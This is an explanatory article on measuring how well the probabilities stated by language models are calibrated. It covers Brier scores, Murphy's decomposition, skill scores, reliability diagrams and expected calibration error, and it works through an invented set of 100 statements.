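# Measuring the calibration of probabilities stated by language models

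## What it means for a stated probability to be calibrated

Calibration is how closely the probabilities a forecaster gives match how often the things forecast turn out to be true. Meteorologists and psychologists developed the idea to judge human forecasters. It applies equally to language models, which will state a probability when asked.

Measuring calibration requires two numbers for each case. The stated probability is a number from 0 to 1 that the model writes in its answer, and the outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. For example, in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which players hold secret roles and most of them try to find the werewolves. One instruction read: "Estimate the probability that player "Jamie" is a Werewolf." The model writes some reasoning and then a number, such as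 0.3. The outcome is unambiguous because the game's record shows Jamie's role.

Calibration is a property of many pairs of probability and outcome, not of a single pair. Suppose a model gives probability 0.3 to Jamie being a werewolf, and Jamie turns out to be one. That doesn't make 0.3 a bad estimate, since things with probability 0.3 do happen. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of research on human judgment, makes the same point with a probability of 0.7. If a person gives 0.7 to one statement and it proves false, the assessment may still have been sound. But if the person gives 0.7 to 10,000 independent statements and only 25 prove true, something is wrong with the assessments.

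### The definition

Write p for a stated probability and Y for the outcome. A model's stated probabilities are calibrated if, for every value p that it uses,

P(Y = 1 | stated p) = p

The bar means "given that", so the condition is that of all the cases to which the model gives probability p, a fraction p turn out true. Dawid used rain as an example in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). A forecaster is well calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on 30 percent of the days for which he forecasts a 30 percent chance of rain, and the same holds for every other probability he states.

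Calibration has to hold at each stated probability separately. Suppose a model assigns 0.1 to half of its cases and 0.9 to the other half, and half of the cases in each group are true. Its average stated probability equals the overall share of true cases, 0.5, but both of the probabilities it states are off by 0.4.

The definition also doesn't require a "true" probability for a single event. Calibration groups days by the forecast they received, so forecasters don't have to agree on which days are just like tomorrow. They would have to agree on that to define the true chance of rain tomorrow as the frequency of rain on such days, and Dawid doubted that they would. This matters for a game of Werewolf, where the program assigns the roles before anyone speaks. Jamie already is or is not a werewolf, and a probability of 0.3 describes what someone with a partial view of the game can reasonably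 expect.

The equation describes long-run frequencies, so a finite set of cases gives only an estimate of its left-hand side. Models also state many different probabilities, so investigators usually group nearby ones before comparing them with observed frequencies. The expected calibration error, for example, averages the gaps between stated probabilities and observed frequencies over these groups.

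### An event, or the model's own answer

A stated probability can be about an event in the world ("Jamie is a werewolf") or about the model's own answer ("my answer is right"). Lichtenstein and colleagues distinguished the two with questions about absinthe. An experimenter can ask how probable it is that absinthe is a precious stone, or can ask what absinthe is and then how probable it is that the answer is correct. In the second case, each respondent supplies the proposition to be judged, so a person who answers "a liqueur" and a person who answers "a Caribbean island" are giving probabilities for different propositions.

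The same equation applies to answers, with Y now equal to 1 when the answer is right. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) used this form in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, where they trained GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic problems.

The choice between scoring probabilities of events and scoring probabilities that a model's own answers are right affects the base rate, which is the share of scored cases whose outcome is 1. With events, the base rate comes from the questions and is the same for every model that faces them. It was about 48 percent in Smolin and Wilder's Werewolf test cases. With a model's own answers, the base rate is the model's accuracy, so two models that take the same quiz can have different base rates. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues,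 2026) used both arrangements. On most of its question sets, the models answered and then gave a probability that they were right. On HaluEval, a set of ready-made answers of which about half are deliberate fabrications, the models only judged the answers they were given, so the share of correct answers was 52 percent for every model.

The range of sensible probabilities also differs. If a model picks the more likely of two options, a probability below 0.5 would contradict its choice, but if someone else names the event, any probability from 0 to 1 can make sense.

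Calibration on one task also doesn't guarantee calibration on the other. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) cites evidence that chat models are more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own output than when the same answer comes from the user.

### Stated probabilities and token probabilities

A language model contains probabilities that it never writes down. It produces text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each step its output layer gives a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying these along an answer gives the token probability of the whole answer:

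p(answer | question) = p(token 1 | question) × p(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

The product of token probabilities tends to be small for long answers, so researchers often take the geometric mean instead. For an answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, the product is 0.36 and the geometric mean is 0.6. A stated probability, by contrast, is a number in the text itself, often called verbalized confidence. Since "0.8" is also text, it has a token probability too, and a model might write "0.8" with token probability 0.35 without contradiction.

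Lin and colleagues distinguish stated probabilities from token probabilities because token probabilities express uncertainty about wording, and a claim can be worded in many ways. If asked for the capital of Australia, a model might give 0.5 to "Canberra", 0.3 to "It is Canberra" and 0.15 to "The capital is Canberra". None of these is the probability that the capital is Canberra, although their sum is roughly that. A complicated claim has too many paraphrases to list. An alternative is to show the model its answer, ask whether it is true, and read the token probability of the word "True". That number is about correctness, but it is still a token probability and not one the model has stated.

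The token probability of a model's answer can depend heavily on the text that comes before it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested this with five open models and four sets of questions. They kept each model's answer, its stated probability and the verdict on whether the answer was right the same, and changed only the text before the answer when they measured its token probability. The geometric mean averaged 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally asked for a guess and a probability. A report of a model's "token confidence" therefore means little unless it also states what text came before the answer.

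Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that people and downstream programs generally see only the generated text, which can include stated probabilities but not token probabilities. They also note that a model can be well calibrated in one and poorly calibrated in the other. Stated probabilities are not necessarily the sounder measurement, because they are sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

### Accuracy and discrimination

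Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, and a model can be calibrated even when its accuracy is low. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right and states a probability of 0.6 for every answer is calibrated. A model that gets 90 right and states 1.0 for every answer is much more accurate but less well calibrated, because ten of the answers it gave as certain are wrong.

Discrimination is how well the stated probabilities separate the cases that turn out true from those that turn out false. If half of a set of statements are true, a model that gives 0.5 to all of them is calibrated but does not discriminate at all. A model that gives 0.3 to every true statement and 0.1 to every false one discriminates perfectly, because any cut-off between the two numbers separates the true statements from the false ones. But it is poorly calibrated, because all of the statements it rated at 0.3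 were true, rather than 30% of them. Someone who had studied the model's record could correct for this, but someone who took the numbers at face value would think every true statement was probably false.

Calibration is easily confused with discrimination. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue for calibration by comparing two models that are each right 90 percent of the time and preferring the one whose errors stand out by their low confidence. They are mostly praising discrimination, because a model that states 0.9 for every answer and is right 90 percent of the time is also calibrated, but its stated probabilities don't flag any errors. Dawid had earlier described the same gap in weather forecasting, where a forecaster who always quotes the long-run frequency of rain is calibrated without being any good. A score such as the Brier score, the mean squared difference between probability and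 outcome, depends on both properties.

### Overconfidence and underconfidence

Lichtenstein and colleagues call an assessor overconfident if fewer statements come true than the stated probability implies, and underconfident if more do. For example, of the statements given a probability of 0.8, 80 percent come true if the assessor is calibrated. If only 70 percent come true, the assessor is overconfident, and if 95 percent do, the assessor is underconfident.

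Michael and colleagues summarized this for a whole test as mean confidence minus accuracy. Across their eleven models, among them GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, average confidence in the chosen answer was 88 percent and accuracy was 79 percent, so the models were overconfident by nine points. This figure depends heavily on the mix of hard and easy questions, and a different mix might have reversed its sign. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the law-school admission test, where they got 58.6 percent right, but all except the smallest were underconfident on the easier science and reading questions. In another task, the models guessed a person's age at death from sex and current age, and stated the probability that the guess was close. On average, they gave a 34.2 percent chance that it was within one year, when the actual chance was 9.6 percent.

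People show the same pattern. In 16 experiments that Lichtenstein and colleagues summarise, the share of correct answers ranged from 43 to 92 percent, while the mean stated probability ranged only from 65 to 86 percent. Subjects gave lower probabilities on harder tests, but not low enough. A loose link between confidence and accuracy is enough to explain this, without boastfulness or any other motive, because it makes confidence too high where accuracy is low and too low where accuracy is high.

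Such errors can lead users who rely on the stated probabilities to make bad decisions. In one of the bets that Smolin and Wilder described to their models, a player gains 2 points if the event is true and loses 1 if it is false, so accepting the bet gains points on average only when the probability is above one third. If a model assigns a probability of 0.4 to a set of events and only a fifth of them are true, a user who accepts this bet on each of them loses 0.4 points per bet on average.

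### A data set of 100 statements

The following invented data set is small enough to work through by hand, and later sections use it to illustrate their measures. A model has given probabilities to 100 statements about events, using only 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9.

| Stated probability | Statements | True | False | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40 | 10 | 30 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 15 | 15 | 0.50 |
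| 0.9 | 30 | 21 | 9 | 0.70 |
| All | 100 | 46 | 54 | 0.46 |

The base rate is 0.46. The probabilities discriminate to some degree, since the share of true statements rises with the stated probability, but the share does not equal the probability at any of the three values. The model is overconfident at 0.6 and 0.9. At 0.2 it is underconfident by the definition above, because 25 percent of the statements given that probability were true.

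That last label depends on how the statements are worded. Assigning 0.2 to "Jamie is a werewolf" implies 0.8 for "Jamie is not a werewolf". If all 40 statements were reworded this way, the model would have assigned 0.8 to statements of which 75 percent came true, which is overconfidence. For events, it is therefore often more informative to check whether the stated probabilities are too extreme, meaning further from 0.5 than the observed frequencies. Here they are too extreme at all three values. The ambiguity does not arise when a model assigns probabilities to its own answers, because the proposition is always that the answer is right.

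Some of the gaps could be luck. If 40 independent statements each had a 0.2 chance of being true, ten or more would be true in over a quarter of such samples, so the top row is weak evidence of miscalibration. The row for 0.9 is stronger evidence, because if 30 independent statements each had a 0.9 chance, 21 or fewer would be true in only about one in 500 samples. Real data often fit these calculations less well, because statements about players in one game are not independent. If Jamie turns out to be a werewolf, the others become less likely to be. Even 100 independent items can be too few to detect miscalibration. Lichtenstein and colleagues reported preliminary simulations of an assessor who says 0.2 where 0.35 would be right and 0.8 where 0.7 would be right. On a test of 100 items, the chance that this assessor looks perfectly calibrated can be as high as one half.

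## Forecasters' tools, 1950 to 1983: the Brier score and the constant forecast

In 1884 J. P. Finley published results from experimental tornado forecasts for the central and eastern United States. He reported accuracy above 95 percent, counting both tornado and no-tornado forecasts. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) recounts how critics responded within six months. Tornadoes are rare, so someone who forecast "no tornado" every day would also have been right nearly every time.

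A forecaster's score needs to be compared with the score a forecaster could get while knowing nothing about the particular day. Between 1950 and 1983, meteorologists and statisticians worked out how to make that comparison for probability forecasts, and evaluators of language models still use their methods.

### The Brier score

In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau observed that it is often easier to work out which forecast will score well than to analyse the weather. A forecaster may then predict something other than what he thinks will happen, which Brier called "hedging" or "playing the system". Brier proposed a score for probability forecasts that would give forecasters no reason to do this.

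For events that either happen or don't, the modern form of the score is

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

where N is the number of cases, pᵢ is the stated probability for case i, and yᵢ is its outcome, 1 or 0. The score is 0 if the forecaster gives 1 to everything that happens and 0 to everything that doesn't, and 1 if the forecaster does the reverse. Saying 0.5 every time earns 0.25 whatever happens.

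Brier's formula added up the squared errors for every category, so a rain forecast's squared error was counted twice, once for "rain" and once for "no rain". His scores for two categories are therefore twice the modern ones and run from 0 to 2. His example was a set of ten rain forecasts that scored 0.19, or 0.095 in the modern form. *A new measure of forecast skill using the Brier score* (1988) reports that the US National Weather Service was by then using a slightly modified version.

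In the invented set of 100 statements, a model gave probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. At 0.9, each of the 21 true statements adds 0.01 to the total squared error and each of the 9 false ones adds 0.81. The total over all 100 statements is 22.9, so the Brier score is 0.229. The nine false statements at 0.9 account for almost a third of the total error because squaring penalizes confident errors heavily.

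### Why honest reporting gives the best expected score

Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability of rain is q but states p. With probability q it rains and the squared error is (1 − p)², and otherwise the squared error is p². The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can't change q(1 − q). The other term, (p − q)², is smallest when p equals q, so the forecaster gets the best expected score by stating what he believes. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. The Brier score is strictly proper, because stating any other probability gives a worse expected score. For example, a forecaster who believes 0.7 expects a score of 0.21 if he says so and 0.30 if he rounds up to 1.

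Many natural-looking scores are not proper. Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, discuss the linear score, which averages the distance between probability and outcome instead of its square. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 expects a linear score of 0.42 if he states 0.7 and only 0.30 if he states 1. He does best by stating 0 or 1 whenever his belief is not exactly 0.5. The logarithmic score, minus the logarithm of the probability he gave to what happened, is proper.

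Propriety matters even when the forecaster isn't trying to maximise the score. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, saw little reason to believe that forecasters want to maximise their expected scores, and used scoring rules to compare forecasters instead. Language models don't state probabilities to improve their Brier scores either, unless someone has trained them to. But an evaluator who used the linear score would rank a model that states 1 and is right 70 percent of the time above one that states 0.7 and is right equally often.

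### Murphy's decomposition

A Brier score of 0.229 could mean that the model stated the wrong numbers, that it failed to tell true statements from false ones, or that the statements were hard to predict. *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (Murphy, 1973) splits the score into three terms, one for each possibility.

To derive them, group the cases by stated probability. Let group k contain a share wₖ of the cases, with stated probability pₖ and observed frequency fₖ, and let b be the base rate over all cases. The algebra for a single forecast also works for a group, with fₖ in place of q:

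mean squared error in group k = (pₖ − fₖ)² + fₖ(1 − fₖ)

Averaging over the groups gives the Brier score as two sums:

Brier = Σ wₖ(pₖ − fₖ)² + Σ wₖfₖ(1 − fₖ)

The weighted average of the frequencies fₖ is b, so the last sum equals b(1 − b) − Σ wₖ(fₖ − b)². Substituting this gives

Brier = Σ wₖ(pₖ − fₖ)² − Σ wₖ(fₖ − b)² + b(1 − b)

or, in Murphy's terms, reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability measures the gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Despite its name, it is a penalty, and a calibrated forecaster has a reliability of 0. Resolution measures how far the observed frequencies in the groups spread around the base rate, and a larger value lowers the Brier score. It depends on how the forecaster sorts cases into groups, not on the probabilities stated for them, so it measures discrimination. Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes and is largest when half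 of them are 1.

The 100 statements have a base rate of 0.46 and give these values:

| Stated probability | Share of cases | Observed frequency | Contribution to reliability | Contribution to resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.4 × 0.05² = 0.0010 | 0.4 × 0.21² = 0.0176 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.3 × 0.10² = 0.0030 | 0.3 × 0.04² = 0.0005 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.3 × 0.20² = 0.0120 | 0.3 × 0.24² = 0.0173 |
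| Sum | 1.0 | | 0.0160 | 0.0354 |

Uncertainty is 0.46 × 0.54 = 0.2484, so the Brier score is 0.016 − 0.0354 + 0.2484 = 0.229, as before. Three quarters of the reliability penalty comes from the statements at 0.9. The statements at 0.6 add almost nothing to resolution, because half of them are true, which is close to the base rate.

Siegert showed in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* that each term is also the Brier score of some forecast or a difference between two such scores. If the observed frequencies 0.25, 0.5 and 0.7 replaced the model's 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, these recalibrated forecasts would score 0.213. Reliability is how much worse the model scores than the recalibrated forecasts (0.229 − 0.213), and resolution is how much better the recalibrated forecasts score than stating the base rate for every case (0.2484 − 0.213). The same differences can split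 up other scores. Bröcker extended the decomposition to proper scores in general in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008).

The recalibrated score of 0.213 is too optimistic because it uses frequencies from the same statements it is scored on. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts through decomposition of the empirical score* makes the general point that decomposing a sample's score overestimates what recalibration could achieve. The effect can be large when there are few forecasts. Siegert took 27 yearly forecasts of whether a European summer would be warmer than the one before and sorted them into five bins, some with only four forecasts. Recalibrating bin by bin put the reliability penalty at 0.022, while fitting a smooth curve to the same forecasts put it at 0.010.

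### The climatological forecast

Meteorologists call the long-run frequency of an event its climatological probability. A climatological forecast is that same probability every day, regardless of current conditions. Outside meteorology, it is called a constant predictor set to the base rate.

This forecast puts all the cases into one group, whose stated probability and observed frequency are both b. Murphy's reliability and resolution terms are therefore both (b − b)² = 0. Only the uncertainty term remains, so the forecast scores b(1 − b), which is 0.2484 for the 100 statements. Any other constant c scores b(1 − b) + (c − b)², which is worse.

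The constant forecast of 0.46 beats the model on calibration alone. Its reliability penalty and expected calibration error are both 0, while the model's reliability penalty is 0.016. But the constant forecast does not discriminate between cases at all, and the model has the better (lower) Brier score, 0.229 against 0.2484.

Brier had already seen that a forecaster with no skill should state the climatological probability, and would get a better score by doing so than by naming the most frequent outcome every time. For an event that happens on 10 percent of days, saying 0.1 every day scores 0.09, which is better than the 0.10 for saying 0 every day. In a series of 85 rain forecasts, rain followed 7 percent of those below 0.20 and 50 percent of those at 0.80 or above, so the forecaster needed to adjust his scale. Brier wrote that even if forecasts matched the observed frequencies well, one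 could not tell how useful they were without knowing how often the forecaster used each part of the scale. The most useful forecasts are generally those near 0 and 1.

A Brier score means little without the base rate b, because the constant forecast's score, b(1 − b), changes with it. If half the cases are true, the constant forecast scores 0.25, so a score of 0.12 is much better. If only a tenth are true, the constant forecast scores 0.09, so 0.12 is worse than a forecast that uses no information about individual cases.

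### The skill score

A skill score expresses the comparison with a baseline as one number:

skill score = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score / baseline's Brier score)

The skill score is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for forecasts no better than the baseline, and negative for worse ones. The model's skill score on the 100 statements is 1 − 0.229/0.2484, or about 0.08. Its squared error is therefore only about 8 percent lower than if it had stated 0.46 for every statement.

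When the baseline is the base rate, the skill score also equals (resolution − reliability) / uncertainty, so a forecaster beats the constant forecast only if its resolution exceeds its reliability penalty. With perfect recalibration, the model's skill score would be 0.0354/0.2484, or 0.14, so miscalibration removes nearly half of the skill that its resolution allows.

Miscalibration can cancel the entire benefit of resolution. Suppose the model had sorted the statements in the same way but assigned probabilities of 0 instead of 0.2 and 1 instead of 0.9. Its resolution would still be 0.0354, but its reliability penalty would rise to 0.055 and its Brier score to 0.268, for a skill score of about −0.08. A negative skill score therefore does not prove that a forecaster has no information, since these forecasts would sort the statements as well as before.

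A skill score depends as much on the baseline as on the forecasts. Siegert argues that the average frequency is often a poor baseline when the data have a trend or a seasonal pattern, because a forecaster without the system under test would use those patterns. His example is forecasts of average European summer temperature, scored by a measure for continuous quantities on which lower is again better. The forecasts scored 0.138. The historical distribution of summer temperatures scored 0.22, but a simple prediction from the previous summer's temperature scored better, at 0.18, because temperatures had a clear trend. The forecasts' skill score is therefore 0.37 against the historical distribution and 0.23 against the simple prediction.

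Simple baselines are still hard to beat in newer settings. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) found that language-model agents' stated confidence did not consistently outperform a baseline that used only the agent's current step number.

### Calibration without information

Dawid's 1982 theorem shows that a forecaster can be confident of his calibration whether or not he forecasts well. It applies to a forecaster whose probabilities of rain are coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability, and who learns each day's outcome before making the next forecast. Days can be selected by any rule that decides whether to include a day before that day's outcome is known. Dawid proved that if the number of selected days keeps growing, the forecaster must be certain that the gap between his average forecast on those days and the share of them on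 which it rains will shrink to zero.

The forecaster's certainty can be mistaken. Kadane's comment, printed with Dawid's paper, gives the example of a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. This person's beliefs are coherent but will soon prove wrong. Oakes (1985) showed more generally that, for any forecasting system, one can define weather in which rain follows a forecast probability of *a* with a frequency other than *a*, so no system is calibrated in every possible world.

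Evaluators can expose an uninformative forecast by choosing which days to check. Dawid considered a forecaster who has seen r rainy days out of n and gives the next day a (r + 1)/(n + 2) probability of rain. After 3 rainy days in 10, he says 4/12, or 0.33. His forecasts approach the long-run frequency of rain, if there is one, so they are calibrated over the whole record. But if rain tends to persist and an evaluator looks only at days that follow a rainy day, it will rain on more of those days than the forecaster predicted. Similarly, a constant forecast equal to the overall frequency is calibrated on the full set of cases but usually miscalibrated on a subset chosen by anything that bears on the outcome.

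DeGroot and Fienberg asked how calibrated forecasters differ from one another. They wrote that a forecaster who states the base rate every day is calibrated "but clearly useless", and called the quality this forecaster lacks refinement. Of two calibrated forecasters, A is at least as refined as B if someone who heard only A's forecasts could turn them into calibrated forecasts with the same distribution as B's, using at most a random device.

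In the recalibrated version of the 100 forecasts, 40 statements have a forecast of 0.25, 30 have 0.5 and 30 have 0.7. Merging the last two groups and forecasting 0.6 for all 60 statements would preserve calibration, because 36 of them are true. Separating the groups again would require more information, because a forecast of 0.6 doesn't indicate which group a statement came from. Merging all the groups gives a forecast of 0.46 for every statement, so the constant forecast is the least refined of all calibrated forecasts. The most refined forecaster says only 0 or 1 and is always right.

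For calibrated forecasts, the reliability term is 0 and the Brier score reduces to the refinement score, Σ wₖfₖ(1 − fₖ), which equals Murphy's uncertainty term minus his resolution term. The refinement score is 0.213 for the three recalibrated groups, 0.219 after merging two of them, and 0.2484 for the constant forecast. DeGroot and Fienberg proved that every strictly proper score splits into a calibration part and a refinement part, and that of two calibrated forecasters, the more refined one always gets the better score.

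Refinement does not rank every pair of forecasters, however. Suppose two calibrated forecasters judge the same 200 statements, half of which are true. One gives 100 statements a probability of 0.25 and the rest 0.75. The other gives 20 statements a probability of 0, another 20 a probability of 1, and the remaining 160 a probability of 0.5. Neither could reproduce the other's forecasts from their own. The first forecaster has the better Brier score, 0.1875 against 0.20, but the worse logarithmic score, 0.562 against 0.555. Both scores are proper, so propriety alone doesn't settle which forecaster is better.

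Averaging the forecasts of two calibrated forecasters can also produce forecasts that are not calibrated. DeGroot and Fienberg considered one forecaster who is always right and another who always states the base rate. With a base rate of 0.46, the average of their forecasts is 0.73 for every true statement and 0.23 for every false one.

Foster and Hart (2022) go further and argue against using calibration to test a forecaster's expertise, because a forecaster can always make the calibration term arbitrarily small. Oakes's construction doesn't prevent this, since it works only if the past record determines the forecast, and a forecaster can choose his numbers partly at random. Foster and Hart recommend the Brier score, which also measures how well the forecaster sorts the cases.

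### Base rates known in advance and base rates computed afterwards

Choosing the constant 0.46 requires counting the 46 true statements first, an advantage the model did not have. Brier noticed the same difficulty in his ten rain forecasts. It rained on 3 of the 10 occasions, so the best constant was 0.3, but a forecaster "doesn't know in advance" how often it will rain and would have to rely on climatological records. If the rate in those records had been 0.2, a constant forecast of 0.2 would have scored 0.44 on Brier's doubled scale, compared with 0.42 for a constant 0.3. The actual forecasts scored 0.19, which gives a skill score of 0.57 against the constant from the records and 0.55 against the constant computed afterwards.

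The difference is small there because 0.2 was a good guess. A constant c chosen in advance scores (c − b)² higher than the constant b. Suppose earlier data had suggested that 30 percent of the 100 statements would be true. The constant 0.30 scores 0.2484 + 0.16² = 0.274, and measured against it, the model's skill score doubles from 0.08 to 0.16. The model gets the extra credit for a better estimate of how many statements would be true overall, not for being better at telling true statements from false ones. Brier thought that a forecaster who recognised such a departure from normal conditions deserved credit for it.

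If the cases are independent, a constant forecast of the sample frequency, counted afterwards, scores slightly better on average than a constant forecast of the exact long-run frequency, because the sample frequency reflects the sample's chance variation. On average, the sample's b(1 − b) is smaller than the long-run value by a fraction 1/N. This is a tenth for 10 cases and a hundredth for 100, so the advantage matters mainly in small tests.

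Computing the baseline afterwards also affects whether the skill score is proper. As Jolliffe and Stephenson explain, a base rate from other data makes the baseline's score a fixed number, and dividing by it leaves the skill score proper. If the base rate comes from the test sample, the divisor depends on the outcomes. The same error then lowers the skill score more in a sample with few events than in a balanced one, and a forecaster may gain by stating a probability he doesn't believe. The distortion disappears as the sample grows.

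The two authors also point out that skill has no natural zero. All constant forecasts are equally uninformed, but a strictly proper scoring rule can't score them all the same, because a constant equal to the true frequency must beat every other constant. They suggest that a forecaster should perhaps have to beat the best forecast anyone could make without skill. For the Brier score, the best constant on a given test set is that set's base rate. It is the stricter baseline for deciding whether a model can tell one case from another, even though nobody could have used it at the time. A base rate from earlier data, or from game rules that fix the number of werewolves, is the fairer baseline for deciding whether the model did better than an uninformed forecaster could have done.

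## Building a reliability diagram and the expected calibration error

The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination. To see calibration separately, forecasters draw a reliability diagram, which plots how often events happened against the probabilities they had stated.

Machine-learning researchers took the diagram from DeGroot and Fienberg's 1983 paper and later reduced it to one number, the expected calibration error (ECE). *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht, 2015) defined the ECE to test the paper's method for correcting a classifier's probabilities. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) used it as the main measure and found that the neural networks of the time were poorly calibrated. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane,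 2025) credits that study with starting a surge of interest in calibration, and counts 82 major metrics, with about ten new ones appearing each year since 2017.

### Drawing the diagram

The data are pairs of a stated probability and an outcome. The evaluator sorts the pairs into bins by stated probability, because there are often too few cases at any exact value to give a useful frequency. The choice of bins affects the result. Bins can have equal width, such as ten bins each a tenth wide, or hold equal numbers of cases. Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues used ten bins, and Guo and colleagues used 15 of equal width. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) used 100 with equal numbers of cases.

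The evaluator also needs a rule for probabilities that fall on the edge of a bin. The bins of Guo and colleagues include their upper edge but not their lower one, so with ten bins a probability of 0.2 belongs to the bin from 0.1 to 0.2. A probability of 0 falls into no bin unless the evaluator adds it to the lowest one. Guo and colleagues didn't need to do this because their networks' confidence in the chosen class could never be 0, but a language model can state 0.

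For each bin, the evaluator computes the mean stated probability and the observed frequency, then plots a point with the mean on the horizontal axis and the frequency on the vertical axis. Some diagrams use the centre of the bin as the horizontal position instead. Lane warns that this can mislead if the cases are spread unevenly across the bin. In the invented set of 100 statements, the model gave 30 statements a probability of 0.9, and 70 percent of them were true. With ten equal-width bins that include their upper edges, these statements fall in the bin centred on 0.85. A point plotted there would suggest a gap of 0.15, when the actual gap is 0.20.

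A diagonal line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) marks perfect calibration. As Guo and colleagues note, the points don't show how many cases each one represents, so the evaluator should add the counts, for example in a histogram above the diagram. If the model had given 0.2 to 80 statements, 0.6 to ten and 0.9 to ten, with the same frequencies as before, the points would be in the same places, but far fewer statements would have a probability that was off by 0.20.

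Each point also needs an interval to show how much of its distance from the diagonal could be luck. A common choice is the standard error, √(f(1 − f)/n), where f is the observed frequency and n is the number of cases in the bin. But if a bin has five cases and all five are true, the standard error is zero, as if five cases had settled the matter. The Wilson interval, named after the statistician E. B. Wilson, avoids this problem. Its limits are

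[f + z²/(2n) ± z√(f(1 − f)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. For five true cases out of five, the interval runs from 0.57 to 1. The formula assumes that the cases are independent, so for several players in one game the interval can be too narrow.

### Reading the diagram

The model's 100 statements give three points. They need no further binning because the model used only three probabilities.

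| Stated probability | Statements | Observed frequency | Wilson interval | Position | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.14 to 0.40 | above the diagonal | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 0.50 | 0.33 to 0.67 | below the diagonal | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 0.70 | 0.52 to 0.83 | below the diagonal | 0.20 |

A point above the diagonal means that the model's probability was too low, because the events happened more often than it implied, and a point below means that it was too high. The intervals at 0.2 and 0.6 include the stated probability, but the interval at 0.9 does not, so only the gap at 0.9 is hard to explain by chance.

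A line through these three points is flatter than the diagonal and crosses it, as happens when a forecaster's probabilities are too extreme. A line steeper than the diagonal would mean the probabilities were too close to the middle. If the points lay on a horizontal line at the base rate, events would be equally frequent whatever the stated probability, so the probabilities would not discriminate at all. In the example curve drawn by Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues, events with a predicted probability of 0.5 happen about 57 percent of the time. They interpret the curve as showing a fairly well calibrated method that tends to give probabilities that are too low.

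When a model gives probabilities that its own answers are right, points below the diagonal show overconfidence and points above it show underconfidence.

Errors that cancel can still leave a point on the diagonal. Suppose a model gives 0.6 to 100 statements, half about history and half about chemistry. If 80 percent of the history statements and 40 percent of the chemistry statements are true, the point is exactly on the diagonal, although 0.6 is too low by 0.2 for history and too high by 0.2 for chemistry. Lane describes a "grouping diagram" that splits each bin into two groups of cases, chosen to make their frequencies differ as much as possible. The evaluator needs some information about each case to draw one. Lin and colleagues found a similar problem in their 2026 study of language-model agents, which gave probabilities at several points during a task. Pooling all the probabilities hid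 overconfidence that appeared only late in the task.

### From the diagram to one number

The ECE is the average vertical distance between the points and the diagonal, weighted by the number of cases at each point:

ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) |fₖ − pₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of cases in bin k, N is the total number of cases, fₖ is the observed frequency in the bin and pₖ is its mean stated probability. For the 100 statements,

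ECE = 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.06 = 0.11

The model's probabilities are therefore off by 11 percentage points on average, and the statements at 0.9 account for more than half of this error. If the three points had 80, 10 and 10 statements, the ECE would be 0.07. Squaring the gaps instead of taking their absolute values would give Murphy's reliability term, which is 0.016 here.

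The binned sum estimates an average over all the cases the model might face, E|P(Y = 1 | p) − p|. An evaluator can't compute this average directly from a finite sample if the probabilities vary continuously, because hardly any two cases share the same p.

Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues also defined the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin. For the 100 statements it is 0.20. It is meant for uses where the worst gap matters more than the average one, but a bin with very few cases can determine it. Guo and colleagues applied one correction method to a network that sorted small photographs into ten classes, and the corrected network had an ECE of 0.54 percent and a maximum calibration error of 72.64 percent. The bin with the largest gap can't contribute more than 0.54 points to the ECE, so it can hold at most 74 of the 10,000 test images. They concluded that the maximum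 error seems very sensitive to the choice of bins and suits small test sets less well.

Neither measure distinguishes overconfidence from underconfidence, because both leave out the sign of the gap. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test of language models' stated probabilities, therefore reports a signed gap as well as the ECE. The signed gap is the mean stated probability minus the share of outcomes that are 1. For the 100 statements, it is 0.53 − 0.46 = 0.07, so the probabilities are too high on average.

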